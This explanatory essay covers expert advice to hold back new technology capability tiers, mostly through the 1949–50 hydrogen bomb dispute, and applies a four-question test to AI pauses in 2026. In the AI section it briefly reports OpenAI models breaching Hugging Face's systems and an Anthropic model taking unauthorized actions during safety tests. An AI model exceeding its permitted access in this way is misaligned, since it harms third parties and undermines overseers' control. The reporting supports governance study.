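# When expert advisory bodies urge restraint on the next tier of AI capability

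## What an advisory body can do, and what it means for its advice to hold

Governments and companies that develop dangerous technologies often ask experts for advice, and sometimes the experts advise them to stop. In AI, a panel of experts might advise a government or company not to train its next, more capable model. The panel cannot stop the training, and a president, minister or chief executive makes the decision. The best-known precedent dates from October 1949, when the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against an all-out program to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them three months later.

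A similar argument about AI was under way at the end of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported that in November the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced models, while the entrepreneur Max Hodak described a training ban as "an exhaustive surveillance state". Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the industry to slow down, but he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are large and that safe AI is possible. A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Development would resume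 only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

An advisory body is a standing or temporary group of experts that recommends but does not decide. A restraint recommendation is advice to delay something, or not to build, train, test or release it. The decision-maker is the person or body that can order the project to go ahead or stop. For example, Amodei can delay a training run at Anthropic, while Hendrycks and Lifland, like an advisory body, can only recommend a delay.

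In AI the decision-maker is usually the company, though a government can take over the role. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government lifted the controls by the end of the month, after a Commerce Department review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

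The advice concerns a new capability tier, meaning an advance in a technology's abilities large enough to need its own decision. The model case is the step from fission bombs to hydrogen bombs, which physicists knew in advance they were facing. AI developers have to define the tiers themselves, usually in a safety framework, their published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet that threshold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The model already existed by then, whereas an adviser who wants to keep anyone from reaching a tier has to argue from a forecast.

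### Training, internal use and release

A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) can hold back at several stages, and it matters a good deal which stage the advisers mean.

Training turns a network of simple processing units into a working model. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network and adjusts its internal settings until it captures the patterns in the data. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also reports that since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and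 from extra computing power at the time of use. This makes advice harder to draft, because a company that agrees not to pre-train a bigger model can still make its existing one considerably more capable.

A developer's staff often use a model internally before anyone outside has access to it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Companies can also give these models permissions that no customer's copy gets, such as the ability to launch training runs. One possible use is building the next model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) singles out that use as potentially concerning, and lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that companies appear to have used internally before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*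 (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its Mythos model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and adds that Anthropic's staff had an average fourfold gain in productivity from a preview version.

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal use. The usual definition covers only models that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can use it too. Under the usual definition, a restraint on internal use would lapse when the model was released, even though the model would keep doing the same work inside the company.

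Release gives customers or the public access to a model. Outsiders can see whether a release has happened, and advisers can base their view on tests of a finished model. But a developer can fully follow advice aimed only at release and still use the model to build a stronger one, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what those summaries should say about internal models.

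In 2026, companies held back on the training, internal use and release of AI models. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it internally for research on improving later models. OpenAI delayed the release of Astra in August because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

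### Four degrees of authority

A decision-maker may be free to disregard an advisory body's advice. This is the default for committees that advise the US federal government. In 1972, Congress declared that their function "should be advisory only", a phrase that appears in the U.S. Code (2010). Under the current wording, which PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees* reproduces, the President or a federal officer alone decides what to do about a committee's recommendations, unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise. Governments can also ignore most of the bodies that now advise them on AI.

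Under a comply-or-explain rule, the decision-maker must follow the advice or publish the reasons for departing from it. Britain uses this rule for its carbon budgets, which limit national emissions over five-year periods. Under section 9 of the *Climate Change Act 2008*, a minister who sets a different level from the one the Committee on Climate Change recommended must publish a statement of reasons. The committee must publish its advice and reasons too, so anyone can compare the two, which makes the advice harder to reject.

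A binding cap is a limit set by experts that the decision-maker may not lawfully exceed. In American fisheries, for example, regional councils set the annual catch limit for each stock of fish, but the limit cannot exceed the catch that the council's scientific committee recommends, as NOAA Fisheries' *Setting an Annual Catch Limit* explains. The scientists have already lowered their figure to allow for uncertainty, and councils often adopt it unchanged.

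The strongest arrangement is to require the body's consent before anyone can issue a permit. U.S. medical research on human subjects works this way. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Review by institution*, a hospital's officials may not approve a study unless its review board has approved it, though they may reject a study the board has approved.

A body that can cap or veto holds part of the decision, so it is no longer purely advisory. Such bodies still belong in the comparison because they show what happens when expert judgment has legal force. Under both the fisheries rule and the research rule, the decision-maker can always be more cautious than the experts, but the experts can never force a project ahead. Anyone proposing similar powers for an AI panel would have to defend this bias toward caution, since delay can also do harm.

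### A test for whether advice holds

Advice holds when the decision-maker adopts the restraint, the restraint lasts as long as the advisers recommended, and nobody evades it by another route. Four questions make this usable across very different cases:

1. Did the decision-maker adopt the restraint?
2. How long did it last, against what the advisers recommended?
3. Did anyone bypass it, by taking the project to a different decision-maker, funder or country?
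4. Would the restraint have happened without the advice?

A developer can follow advice only in part. In August 2026, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while smaller-scale training went ahead. Whether that counts as following advice to stop training depends on the exact advice, which is one reason to consult the original wording where it survives.

Duration needs the same care. A two-week pause satisfies advice to wait two weeks, but it falls far short of the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks it would take to get the risk very low. A company can also withdraw a commitment before having to act on it. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it rolled that commitment back in February 2026, as Axios noted. If advisers recommend conditional restraint, which continues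 only while rivals also hold back, a decision-maker who resumes work after a rival races ahead is still following the advice.

A bypass is easy to miss because it may happen years later and somewhere else. For example, a ministry might stop funding a project that a private company then picks up, or a country might forbid an experiment and the researchers move abroad. In both cases, the capability is developed even though the original decision-maker did everything the advisers asked.

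The question of what would have happened without the advice is meant to establish who deserves credit for a restraint. A restraint can be adopted, last and never be bypassed even if the advisers had no influence on it.

Answering these questions does not settle whether the advice was good. A president or chief executive has to weigh rivals, budgets and forgone benefits, and experts on a technology may have no special insight into any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Advice against an unbuilt tier is always early, and the decision-maker will sometimes be right to refuse it.

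### Why the record is hard to read

People mostly remember the cases in which advice to hold back failed, so a reader who knew only the famous cases would probably conclude that such advice never works. When a government overrules its advisers and builds a weapon, historians write about it, but when a government quietly takes the advice, the only trace may be a file in an archive.

Searching for successes produces the opposite bias. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argued in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies, even though many people at the time thought their development inevitable. His preliminary list had about 160 candidates, many of which he said needed much more analysis. A list of restraints leaves out every case in which someone urged restraint and failed, so nobody can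 calculate a success rate from it.

Some cases are hard to classify. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what AI researchers have taken from nuclear history, including Katja Grace's study of Leo Szilárd, the physicist who tried to persuade his colleagues to keep early fission research secret. Grace judged his success limited or ambiguous at best, but thought his efforts had probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of where their research might lead. Szilárd does poorly if judged by whether his advice was adopted, but he probably still had some influence.

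Advisers also adjust their advice to what they think the decision-maker will accept. Suppose ten panels each conclude in private that a project should stop. Six expect a refusal, so they recommend extra safeguards instead. The other four recommend a halt, and three get one. The public record then shows a 75 percent success rate for recommendations to halt, although only three of the ten panels got what they thought necessary. Advisers who expect to bargain can also distort the record the other way, by asking for more than they want. Private papers, where they exist, are about the only way to find out what advisers actually thought.

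Some projects stop for reasons unrelated to expert advice, such as running over budget, not working, or losing out to something cheaper. Early electric cars, for example, had batteries that could not compete with the combustion engine. That may be the whole reason they failed, though one can also describe them as a path society chose not to take. A decision-maker who has already lost faith in a project may also welcome a panel's objections as a public reason to cancel it.

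The AI pauses of summer 2026 show how hard it can be to separate causes. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and an Anthropic model had taken unauthorized actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. These incidents prompted more than 1,100 employees of four leading AI companies to sign an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if needed. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks, and some people in the industry credited the letter.

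That seems to give the letter too much credit. OpenAI attributed its slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra, and did not mention the letter. The breaches could have prompted both the letter and the pauses, in which case the companies might have paused without it. The letter also asked for a standing mechanism involving the government, not a pause of a few weeks. Amodei signed it, so he was in effect advising himself. Lotz reported that Amodei later stressed that no security incident had prompted Anthropic's November delay. This removes one rival explanation but doesn't show that outside advice made the difference, because Amodei may have reached the view on his own.

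### What different kinds of evidence can show

The best evidence about a single decision is the documents from the time. Those from 1949 and 1950 record what the advisers recommended and give some idea of why Truman rejected their advice. They don't show what the Soviet Union would have done if he had accepted it. Any answer to that question is counterfactual and only as reliable as its assumptions.

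Formal models and experiments can isolate a cause because a researcher can change one feature of the advice, keep everything else fixed and see how the response changes. However, the stakes in such studies are small, and the participants are not heads of government. Other historical cases, from weapons and reactors to civilian research, help show whether 1949 was typical, although adding them does not fully remove the bias in which cases are remembered.

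Drug regulators, fishery councils and climate committees regularly receive advice and keep a record of it, including in routine cases, so researchers can calculate how often they follow a recommendation to say no. But a decision about one drug or one year's catch has much lower stakes than a decision about a new class of weapon.

The record of AI companies and governments up to December 2026 bears most directly on the question of the next model. But it is short, most of its pauses are only months old, and much of the information comes from the companies that paused.

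## How the advice against the hydrogen bomb was given and overruled, 1949–1950

American physicists began discussing the hydrogen bomb in 1942, and a few people at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, kept working on the theory after the war. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, cite a recollection by Edward Teller, the physicist who pushed hardest for the weapon, that only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, the longest of them for eight months. Hewlett and Duncan, in *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), write that President Truman seemed to know nothing about it as late as October 1949. Within four months, he publicly committed the United States to pursuing it.

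### A weapon with no upper limit

The atomic bombs of the 1940s got their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy uranium or plutonium nuclei. The hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the "Super", would get most of its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join. Its main fuel was deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is plentiful in water and cheap to separate.

Igniting the deuterium was the hard part. Norris Bradbury, who directed Los Alamos, put the necessary temperature at about 400 million degrees, hotter than an exploding atomic bomb. The designers hoped to use a fission bomb to ignite tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that ignites at a lower temperature, and to use the burning tritium to ignite the deuterium, but nobody in 1949 could show that this would work. Reactors would also have to make the tritium, using up neutrons that could otherwise produce plutonium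 for fission bombs, and half of any tritium stock decays in a little over twelve years.

If the Super worked, it could be made as large as its makers liked, because adding deuterium makes a bigger explosion. The AEC expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The area destroyed grows more slowly, roughly as the energy to the power of two-thirds, so a hundredfold increase in energy destroys about twenty times the area, and a thousandfold increase about a hundred times. One weapon would still destroy hundreds of square miles. The AEC normally settled weapons improvements with the Defense Department, but the commissioners thought the Super important enough to take to the President, which suggests they saw it as a new capability tier.

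The line between fission and fusion weapons was a little blurred, because Los Alamos was also planning a "booster", a fission bomb with a small amount of deuterium and tritium at its core to increase the blast. The scientists who opposed the Super supported the booster, so they did not object to fusion as such.

### The question and the weekend

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. An American plane picked up the radioactive debris over the North Pacific, and Truman announced the discovery on September 23. In October he approved the AEC's existing plans to expand production of fission bombs.

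In a memorandum sent to the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, on October 5, Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, argued that the American lead was now only relative and would shrink. He called for a bolder response, a "quantum jump", meaning an effort on the Super comparable, if necessary, to the one that produced the first atomic bomb. Strauss was one of the Super's strongest supporters, but he also helped to bring about the advice against it by urging his colleagues to consult their standing committee of outside advisers.

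The President appointed the advisory committee's nine members. Its chairman, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed Los Alamos during the war. On October 21, Sumner Pike, the AEC's acting chairman, wrote to ask him what the AEC should stop doing and what more it should do for the common defense. On the Super, Pike asked whether the United States would use such a bomb if it had one, how many scientists and what facilities it would require, and whether it would be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing weapons. These questions were as much about strategy as about physics. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, later accused the scientists of going far beyond their competence, but the AEC had invited at least some of their advice on strategy.

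Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington from October 28 to 30. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, a chemist at Berkeley, was in Sweden. He had written to Oppenheimer two weeks earlier that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the Super but was "unable to come to the conclusion that we should not" make one. His letter was the only written support for the Super from any member. Hewlett and Duncan could not establish whether Oppenheimer discussed it with the others, but Galison and Bernstein think some of them may have seen it before the meeting formally began.

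The outcome was uncertain. A week before the meeting, Oppenheimer had told James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member, that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He worried that the country would come to rely on it as its salvation. According to Lilienthal's diary, the physicist Enrico Fermi said on the Saturday that they had to explore the weapon, and his colleague Isidor Rabi expected the government to go ahead whatever they said. Conant opposed the weapon on moral grounds. General Omar Bradley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the meeting that the Super's main advantage would be psychological.

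By Sunday all eight opposed an all-out effort. Oppenheimer later attributed his change of mind to Conant, and Lilienthal thought that without Conant the committee might well have favored the Super. The eight opinions were therefore less independent than the names on the report would suggest. The members also reached their position in one weekend, and several of them had seen the subject quite differently earlier in the month.

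### What the committee recommended

In Part I of its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended what amounts to a substantial arms buildup without the hydrogen bomb. It asked for urgent studies of new plants to make more material for fission bombs, and advised the AEC not to rule out projects for being expensive. It also recommended more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use and a new reactor to supply neutrons.

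The reactor complicated the advice because it could make tritium for the Super as well as material for other weapons. The majority asked the AEC and its contractors to understand that the reactor was not "intended as a step in the super program", but stating that intention would do little to constrain how anyone used the reactor once it was running.

Part II dealt with feasibility. The AEC would need a supply of tritium, better theory, workable engineering designs and a series of tests to find out whether a fission bomb would ignite the mixture. Only an actual test would add much confidence, and it might take many tests to find a design that worked or to establish that none would. Even so, the committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It was unsure whether the Super would be cheaper than fission bombs for the area destroyed.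 But it had no doubt that nobody could confine the weapon to military targets, and that using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

The committee wrote that its reasons came "in large part" from the technical nature of the project. It's hard to agree, because the committee itself estimated better than even odds of success. Those odds are a reasonable gamble for anyone who wants the weapon, and uncertainty about the design is as much a reason for careful research as for stopping. The case for stopping rested mainly on what the bomb would do to people and to the arms race.

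In Part III, all eight members said they hoped to avoid the development of the weapon and thought it would be wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort. They wanted the government to declassify enough information for a public statement. They disagreed about what the United States should promise and attached two separate opinions.

Six members signed the majority annex: Conant, Oppenheimer, the physicist Lee DuBridge, the metallurgist Cyril Smith, the engineer Hartley Rowe and Oliver Buckley, who ran Bell Laboratories. They wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the weapon. "We believe a super bomb should never be produced", they wrote, because it might become "a weapon of genocide" and its existence would be an intolerable threat to the human race. They did not expect an American program to deter the Soviet Union from starting its own, and they argued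 that if the Soviets used the weapon, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its existing atomic bombs. They also saw a chance to set an example by placing some limit on total war.

Fermi and Rabi used harsher language and made a more flexible proposal. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." They wanted the President to tell the world that starting to develop it was wrong on ethical grounds, and at the same time to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build one. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because existing instruments would probably detect a rival's test, as they had just detected the Soviet atomic test.

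In Part III the committee described this second position, held by Fermi and Rabi, as conditional on the Soviet response, an early example of conditional restraint. Their annex does not spell out what should follow a refusal. Hewlett and Duncan presume that Fermi and Rabi would then have reluctantly favored development, which is hard to reconcile with their calling the weapon evil in any light. Galison and Bernstein criticize both groups for not explaining their positions. If the United States could safely do without the Super even when the Soviets had one, as the majority held, Fermi and Rabi needed to say why the Soviet response mattered.

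The committee returned to the subject in early December, and Oppenheimer reported that no member wanted to change his view. But individual letters show some movement. Buckley still opposed a "hysterical" all-out program but no longer thought the country should publicly renounce research, and he wanted a thorough study of the design and its effects. His position was fairly close to the order Truman gave eight weeks later.

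To answer Pike's question about military worth, DuBridge estimated that about thirty fission bombs could do the job of one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would use the fissionable material of four fission bombs, plus reactor time that could have produced four more, so building one would mean giving up eight. That gave the Super an advantage of nearly four to one, but after allowing for other costs, he judged it two to three times cheaper for the area destroyed. He thought this gain was too small to justify the project, though a general might have read the same figures as a reason to build it.

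### A divided commission

The advice had to pass through the AEC, which weakened it. Lilienthal sent Truman the commissioners' joint memorandum on November 9 (Lilienthal 1949, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*). He, Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth recommended against developing the weapon "at this time", whereas the committee's majority had written "never" ten days earlier. Smyth asked for an early review and argued that Truman could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

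The other two commissioners, Strauss and the lawyer Gordon Dean, wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction. If that failed, and the Defense Department agreed, they wanted the United States to build the bomb and announce that it was doing so. Dean wrote that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, alarm Western Europe and have no good effect on the Kremlin.

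All five accepted the same technical premises, which could support either side. They agreed that the Soviets could probably develop a Super in about the same time as the Americans, which was a reason to hurry. They also saw a reason to do without it, since by 1956 a Super program might not let the United States destroy a much larger area in retaliation than it could by making more fission bombs.

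Lilienthal was also a weak advocate by this point. He had handed Truman his resignation two days before delivering the report, after nineteen years in government. Oppenheimer doubted that Lilienthal still had the energy to push a hard decision through the commission. The committee's secretary, John Manley, stayed in Washington to make sure nobody forgot the report.

### The campaign around the advisers

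Before the advisers met, Truman had in effect asked for the issue to reach him by a second route that bypassed them. On October 5 Strauss had lunch with Admiral Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, and told him about the Super. Souers told Truman, who wanted Strauss to force the issue up to the White House quickly.

Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, physicists at Berkeley, also pressed for the Super. They visited Teller at Los Alamos on October 7, and he suggested that they could help most by promoting a reactor to make tritium. Three days later they had lunch with McMahon and told him that the Soviets might be ahead, and that for the first time they feared losing a war. They had no direct evidence of a Soviet Super project, but they reasoned that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa was an authority on light elements, and that a country behind in fission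 bombs would have good reason to skip ahead. On October 17, a week after the lunch, McMahon wrote to the AEC that there was "reason to fear" the Soviets had given the Super top priority.

Teller concentrated his efforts on Los Alamos and Congress. He warned his colleagues that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless", and he strongly impressed members of the Joint Committee who toured the laboratory in late October. On November 2 he had a meeting with McMahon in Washington, arranged weeks earlier. McMahon said that the advisers' report had made him sick.

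From then on the advocates wrote to the President or to his cabinet. Karl Compton, who had just chaired the Pentagon's research board, told Truman on November 9 that renouncing the bomb without inspection was foolish. McMahon sent him a five-thousand-word letter on November 21. Two days later the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told Defense Secretary Louis Johnson that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not. Strauss followed on November 25 with his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, which quoted a 1945 report in which Oppenheimer, Fermi and others had urged research on fusion weapons.

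Rabi later complained that the bomb's supporters had broken the rules by lobbying. This seems unfair because, as Galison and Bernstein point out, Oppenheimer was lobbying too, and he had official channels that his opponents lacked. He met Secretary of State Dean Acheson in private, and asked whether the AEC would object if his committee went straight to the President. Rabi had a better point when he regretted that the committee's members had gone home after their October meeting, since their opponents kept lobbying Congress and the Pentagon for three months.

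In *Super Bomb* (2019), the political scientists Ken Young and Warner Schilling trace the dispute to the separate interests of organizations such as the AEC, Los Alamos, the Pentagon and Congress. Much of the record fits this explanation. Lawrence wanted his laboratory to build the tritium reactor and had already put Alvarez in charge of the project. Lilienthal had been fighting the Pentagon since the spring over its refusal to explain how many weapons it needed and why. Interests explain the scientists' positions less well. Hans Bethe, a leading theorist, was close to joining Teller's project until he had a long talk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with such bombs would leave behind. Robert Serber went to Washington to argue for Lawrence's reactor, but over lunch he sided with Oppenheimer.

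### The case for building

The argument for building the hydrogen bomb started from Soviet capability. At about the time of the commissioners' report, Strauss put three written questions to Smyth, who opposed the bomb. Smyth answered yes to the first two, which asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb and whether it was reasonable to assume that they might try. The third asked whether the United States could then risk not having one. Anyone who answers yes to the first two needs a good answer to the third, but Smyth wrote "I don't know" before turning to America's share of responsibility for the international situation.

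The majority replied that atomic bombs would deter a Soviet Super just as well. That addressed a Soviet attack but did little to address fear or blackmail. The chemist Harold Urey warned in January that a Soviet government with the only hydrogen bombs would probably issue an ultimatum. Dean worried that the alliance with Western Europe, which already depended on American atomic weapons for its defense against a much larger Soviet army, might weaken even if no one dropped a bomb.

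McMahon told Truman that "if we let Russia get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain", while getting it first would give the country a chance of saving itself. On this view, wrongly renouncing the hydrogen bomb could destroy the country, which was far worse than losing money and some fission bombs to a wasted program.

He also attacked the moral distinction between the Super and fission bombs. By his figures, the bombing of Hamburg had killed 135,000 people, a single fire raid on Tokyo 85,000 and the Hiroshima bomb 65,000. He asked why it was worse to scorch 1,000 square miles with one Super than to destroy the same area with 143 fission bombs. This was an effective reply to a committee that had just recommended making more fission bombs. DuBridge answered that the country could worsen its moral position by degrees, so even a bad record did not excuse adding to it. The committee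 could also point out that some military targets are the right size for a fission bomb, but very few targets besides cities are large enough for a Super.

Some of the advocates were open to diplomacy. McMahon wanted to offer to give up the weapon in exchange for enforceable controls, and he thought a country that made such an offer would keep its moral standing. Acheson doubted that the United States could achieve anything by going first. After hearing Oppenheimer's case, he asked an aide how anyone could "persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'".

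Perhaps the most persuasive argument against renunciation was that nobody knew whether the weapon was possible, and renouncing it would leave the government guessing about a threat it expected its rival to investigate. The Chiefs wanted to find out because the answer would affect their defense planning, whatever the country later decided to build. Teller had likewise asked Los Alamos either to develop a Super or to establish with reasonable confidence that it was not feasible. The Chiefs estimated that developing a single weapon to settle the matter would cost $100 million to $200 million, which they thought the country could afford without disrupting other programs.

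Advocates of the Super had a serious argument against letting the Soviets alone have it, but they had done much less to show what military use an American one would have. Robert LeBaron, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the AEC, admitted in November 1949 that analysts had not thought deeply about how to use the bomb, but argued that new weapons always suggest new uses. In February 1950, after the decision, Pike asked him whether the military had established a requirement for it, and he said that it had not. This does not settle whether restraint could have kept the Soviets from building the bomb.

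### How secrecy affected the debate

After the AEC gave Truman a divided report, he told Lilienthal on November 18 that he was asking Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal himself to study the matter as a committee. Johnson favored the bomb and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson's view would decide the recommendation. When they met on December 22, Johnson insisted that the question was technical, Lilienthal replied that the whole course of mankind depended on it, and they reached no conclusion. The three did not meet again until January 31, partly because Acheson and Johnson distrusted each other.

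Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado had already mentioned the hydrogen bomb on television on November 1, while complaining about scientists who leaked secrets, and the *Washington Post* reported his remark on November 18. In response, Truman forbade government employees and scientific advisers to discuss the subject in public. His order silenced Oppenheimer's committee, but senators and prominent supporters of the bomb outside the government were still free to press him through the newspapers, as they did in January.

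Secrecy also hampered the advisers inside the government. On January 13 the Joint Chiefs finished a detailed rebuttal of the committee's views. Truman thought the rebuttal "made a lot of sense", and it did the committee more damage than any other paper. Lilienthal wanted to send it to Oppenheimer for a response, but the White House classed it as confidential advice to the President and would let him show it only to the other commissioners, so the committee never had the chance to answer it.

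Conant and others on the losing side later blamed secrecy for their defeat, but polling suggests that openness would have given them only part of what they wanted. In a Gallup poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 percent supported building the bomb and 18 percent opposed it, but about half said they would rather seek an agreement with the Soviets first. A public debate might have helped Fermi and Rabi's proposal, or Dean's, much more than the majority's call for unconditional renunciation.

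### Deciding to continue

By late January, Smyth and Pike would no longer defend their November positions when Congress questioned them. Acheson told Lilienthal that the pressure was now too great for further delay to allow the calm review he wanted. Acheson's aide Gordon Arneson had prepared a compromise under which the AEC would find out whether the bomb was feasible. The President would put off any decision on producing more than the tests required until the State and Defense departments had reviewed national policy.

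The three men met again on the morning of January 31, 1950. Johnson asked them to remove the clause that put off the decision on production, and Acheson agreed. Lilienthal argued that the country was relying too heavily on weapons of mass destruction and should examine that policy first, but he went along with the recommendation. They then met with Truman for seven minutes. He said that the United States should never use these weapons but that Soviet behavior left him no choice but to make them. When Lilienthal began to explain his objections, Truman interrupted to say that a quiet study might have been possible before Senator Johnson's remark.

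Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, announced that he had told the AEC to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. According to *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), a letter to Lilienthal the same day directed the AEC to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible, at a scale and pace to be agreed with the Defense Department, and barred the release of further official information about it.

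The word "continue" was accurate, since Los Alamos had never quite stopped work on the hydrogen bomb. But it made the advisers' position look strange, because Oppenheimer's committee had supported that slow program since 1947 and never explained why research that was acceptable in August had become intolerable in October. LeBaron had complained in November that he could not see why there was "so much fuss about speeding up a program" that already existed. Oddly, it was Lilienthal who asked for the public statement to make clear that the work was not new. Galison and Bernstein suggest that he may have wanted to protect the AEC from charges that it had neglected the country's defenses.

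In a 1961 article, Schilling described the outcome as a way to decide without actually choosing. On January 31, Truman ordered the smallest step that would satisfy the bomb's supporters, and left open whether to produce the weapon and what to use it for. In December, Manley had asked whether the nation could decide to develop the Super and still avoid building it. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council strategic review that Truman also ordered on January 31, reproduces a warning from the January recommendation that a feasibility program might prejudge "the more fundamental decisions". Schilling's description suits Truman's decision well, but it makes the remaining choice sound more open than it was. Arneson had conceded in his paper that further work would be hard to stop if the bomb proved feasible, and Johnson had removed the clause that would have forced a second decision.

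In late January, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, confessed to British investigators that he had spied for the Soviet Union. Hewlett and Duncan record that the AEC's commissioners first heard of his treason on February 2, two days after Truman announced his decision, although writers sometimes give the confession as a reason for that decision. It did increase the pressure for what came next, because Fuchs had taken part in wartime discussions of the hydrogen bomb, and two generals who assessed the damage concluded that his information could significantly help the Soviets. On February 24 Johnson asked Truman for an "all-out program".

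On March 10, Truman approved a second, secret order for the AEC to prepare to produce tritium and other materials for hydrogen bombs in quantity. The order also authorized a test of the principles. The officials who drafted it warned him that nobody could speed up the essential tests or guarantee their success.

Truman rejected the advice in both annexes. His first order was consistent with the narrower statement that all eight advisers had agreed on, which opposed an all-out effort at that moment. The order did not require a crash program, and even the Joint Chiefs had seen no need for one in January. Less than six weeks later, Truman asked for preparations on a larger scale. Smyth told Congress in January that the three months of argument had not seriously delayed the work at Los Alamos.

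### What happened to the advisers

Lilienthal brought the news to Oppenheimer's committee on the afternoon of January 31, and wrote in his diary that the meeting was "like a funeral party", especially when he told them they were all gagged. Some members wondered whether to resign, but Lilienthal urged them not to because the public would see it as a protest. Oppenheimer needed particular encouragement to stay. In March the AEC forbade its employees and consultants to discuss even unclassified technical facts about hydrogen bombs, though it later relaxed the order.

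Oppenheimer left the committee when his term ended in 1952. The archived Wikipedia article *United States Atomic Energy Commission* credits McMahon with blocking his reappointment, but that is weak evidence for a claim about motive. In 1954 the AEC, which Strauss now chaired, held a security hearing on Oppenheimer, withdrew his clearance and declared him a security risk. His advice on the hydrogen bomb was only part of the case, which also covered his past associations with Communists.

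Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb was a prominent part of the case against him. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reprints an exchange in which Roger Robb, the lawyer questioning him, asked whether he had opposed the bomb at any time or only in 1949. Oppenheimer said that the committee had told the AEC its opposition could not be permanent. Robb then read him the sentence saying that a super bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer agreed that it opposed the program itself and not merely a crash program. Oppenheimer had also testified that he did not know Seaborg's views before the October meeting. When Robb produced Seaborg's letter, Oppenheimer said he had forgotten it and admitted that his testimony was untrue.

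Hewlett and Duncan argue that the opponents gave up their protection as technical advisers when they objected on nontechnical grounds. They have a point, although in a purely technical report the advisers would have told Truman that the bomb would probably work. The hearing gave later advisers a reason to avoid words like "never" and to keep their dissenting letters on file. In a 1957 interview with Schilling, Oppenheimer suggested that going along with Conant had been a mistake. He recalled that his secretary had been surprised in 1949 that the report differed from his earlier position, and had predicted that it would get him into a lot of trouble.

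## Whether restraint on the hydrogen bomb could have worked, and how far the case applies to AI

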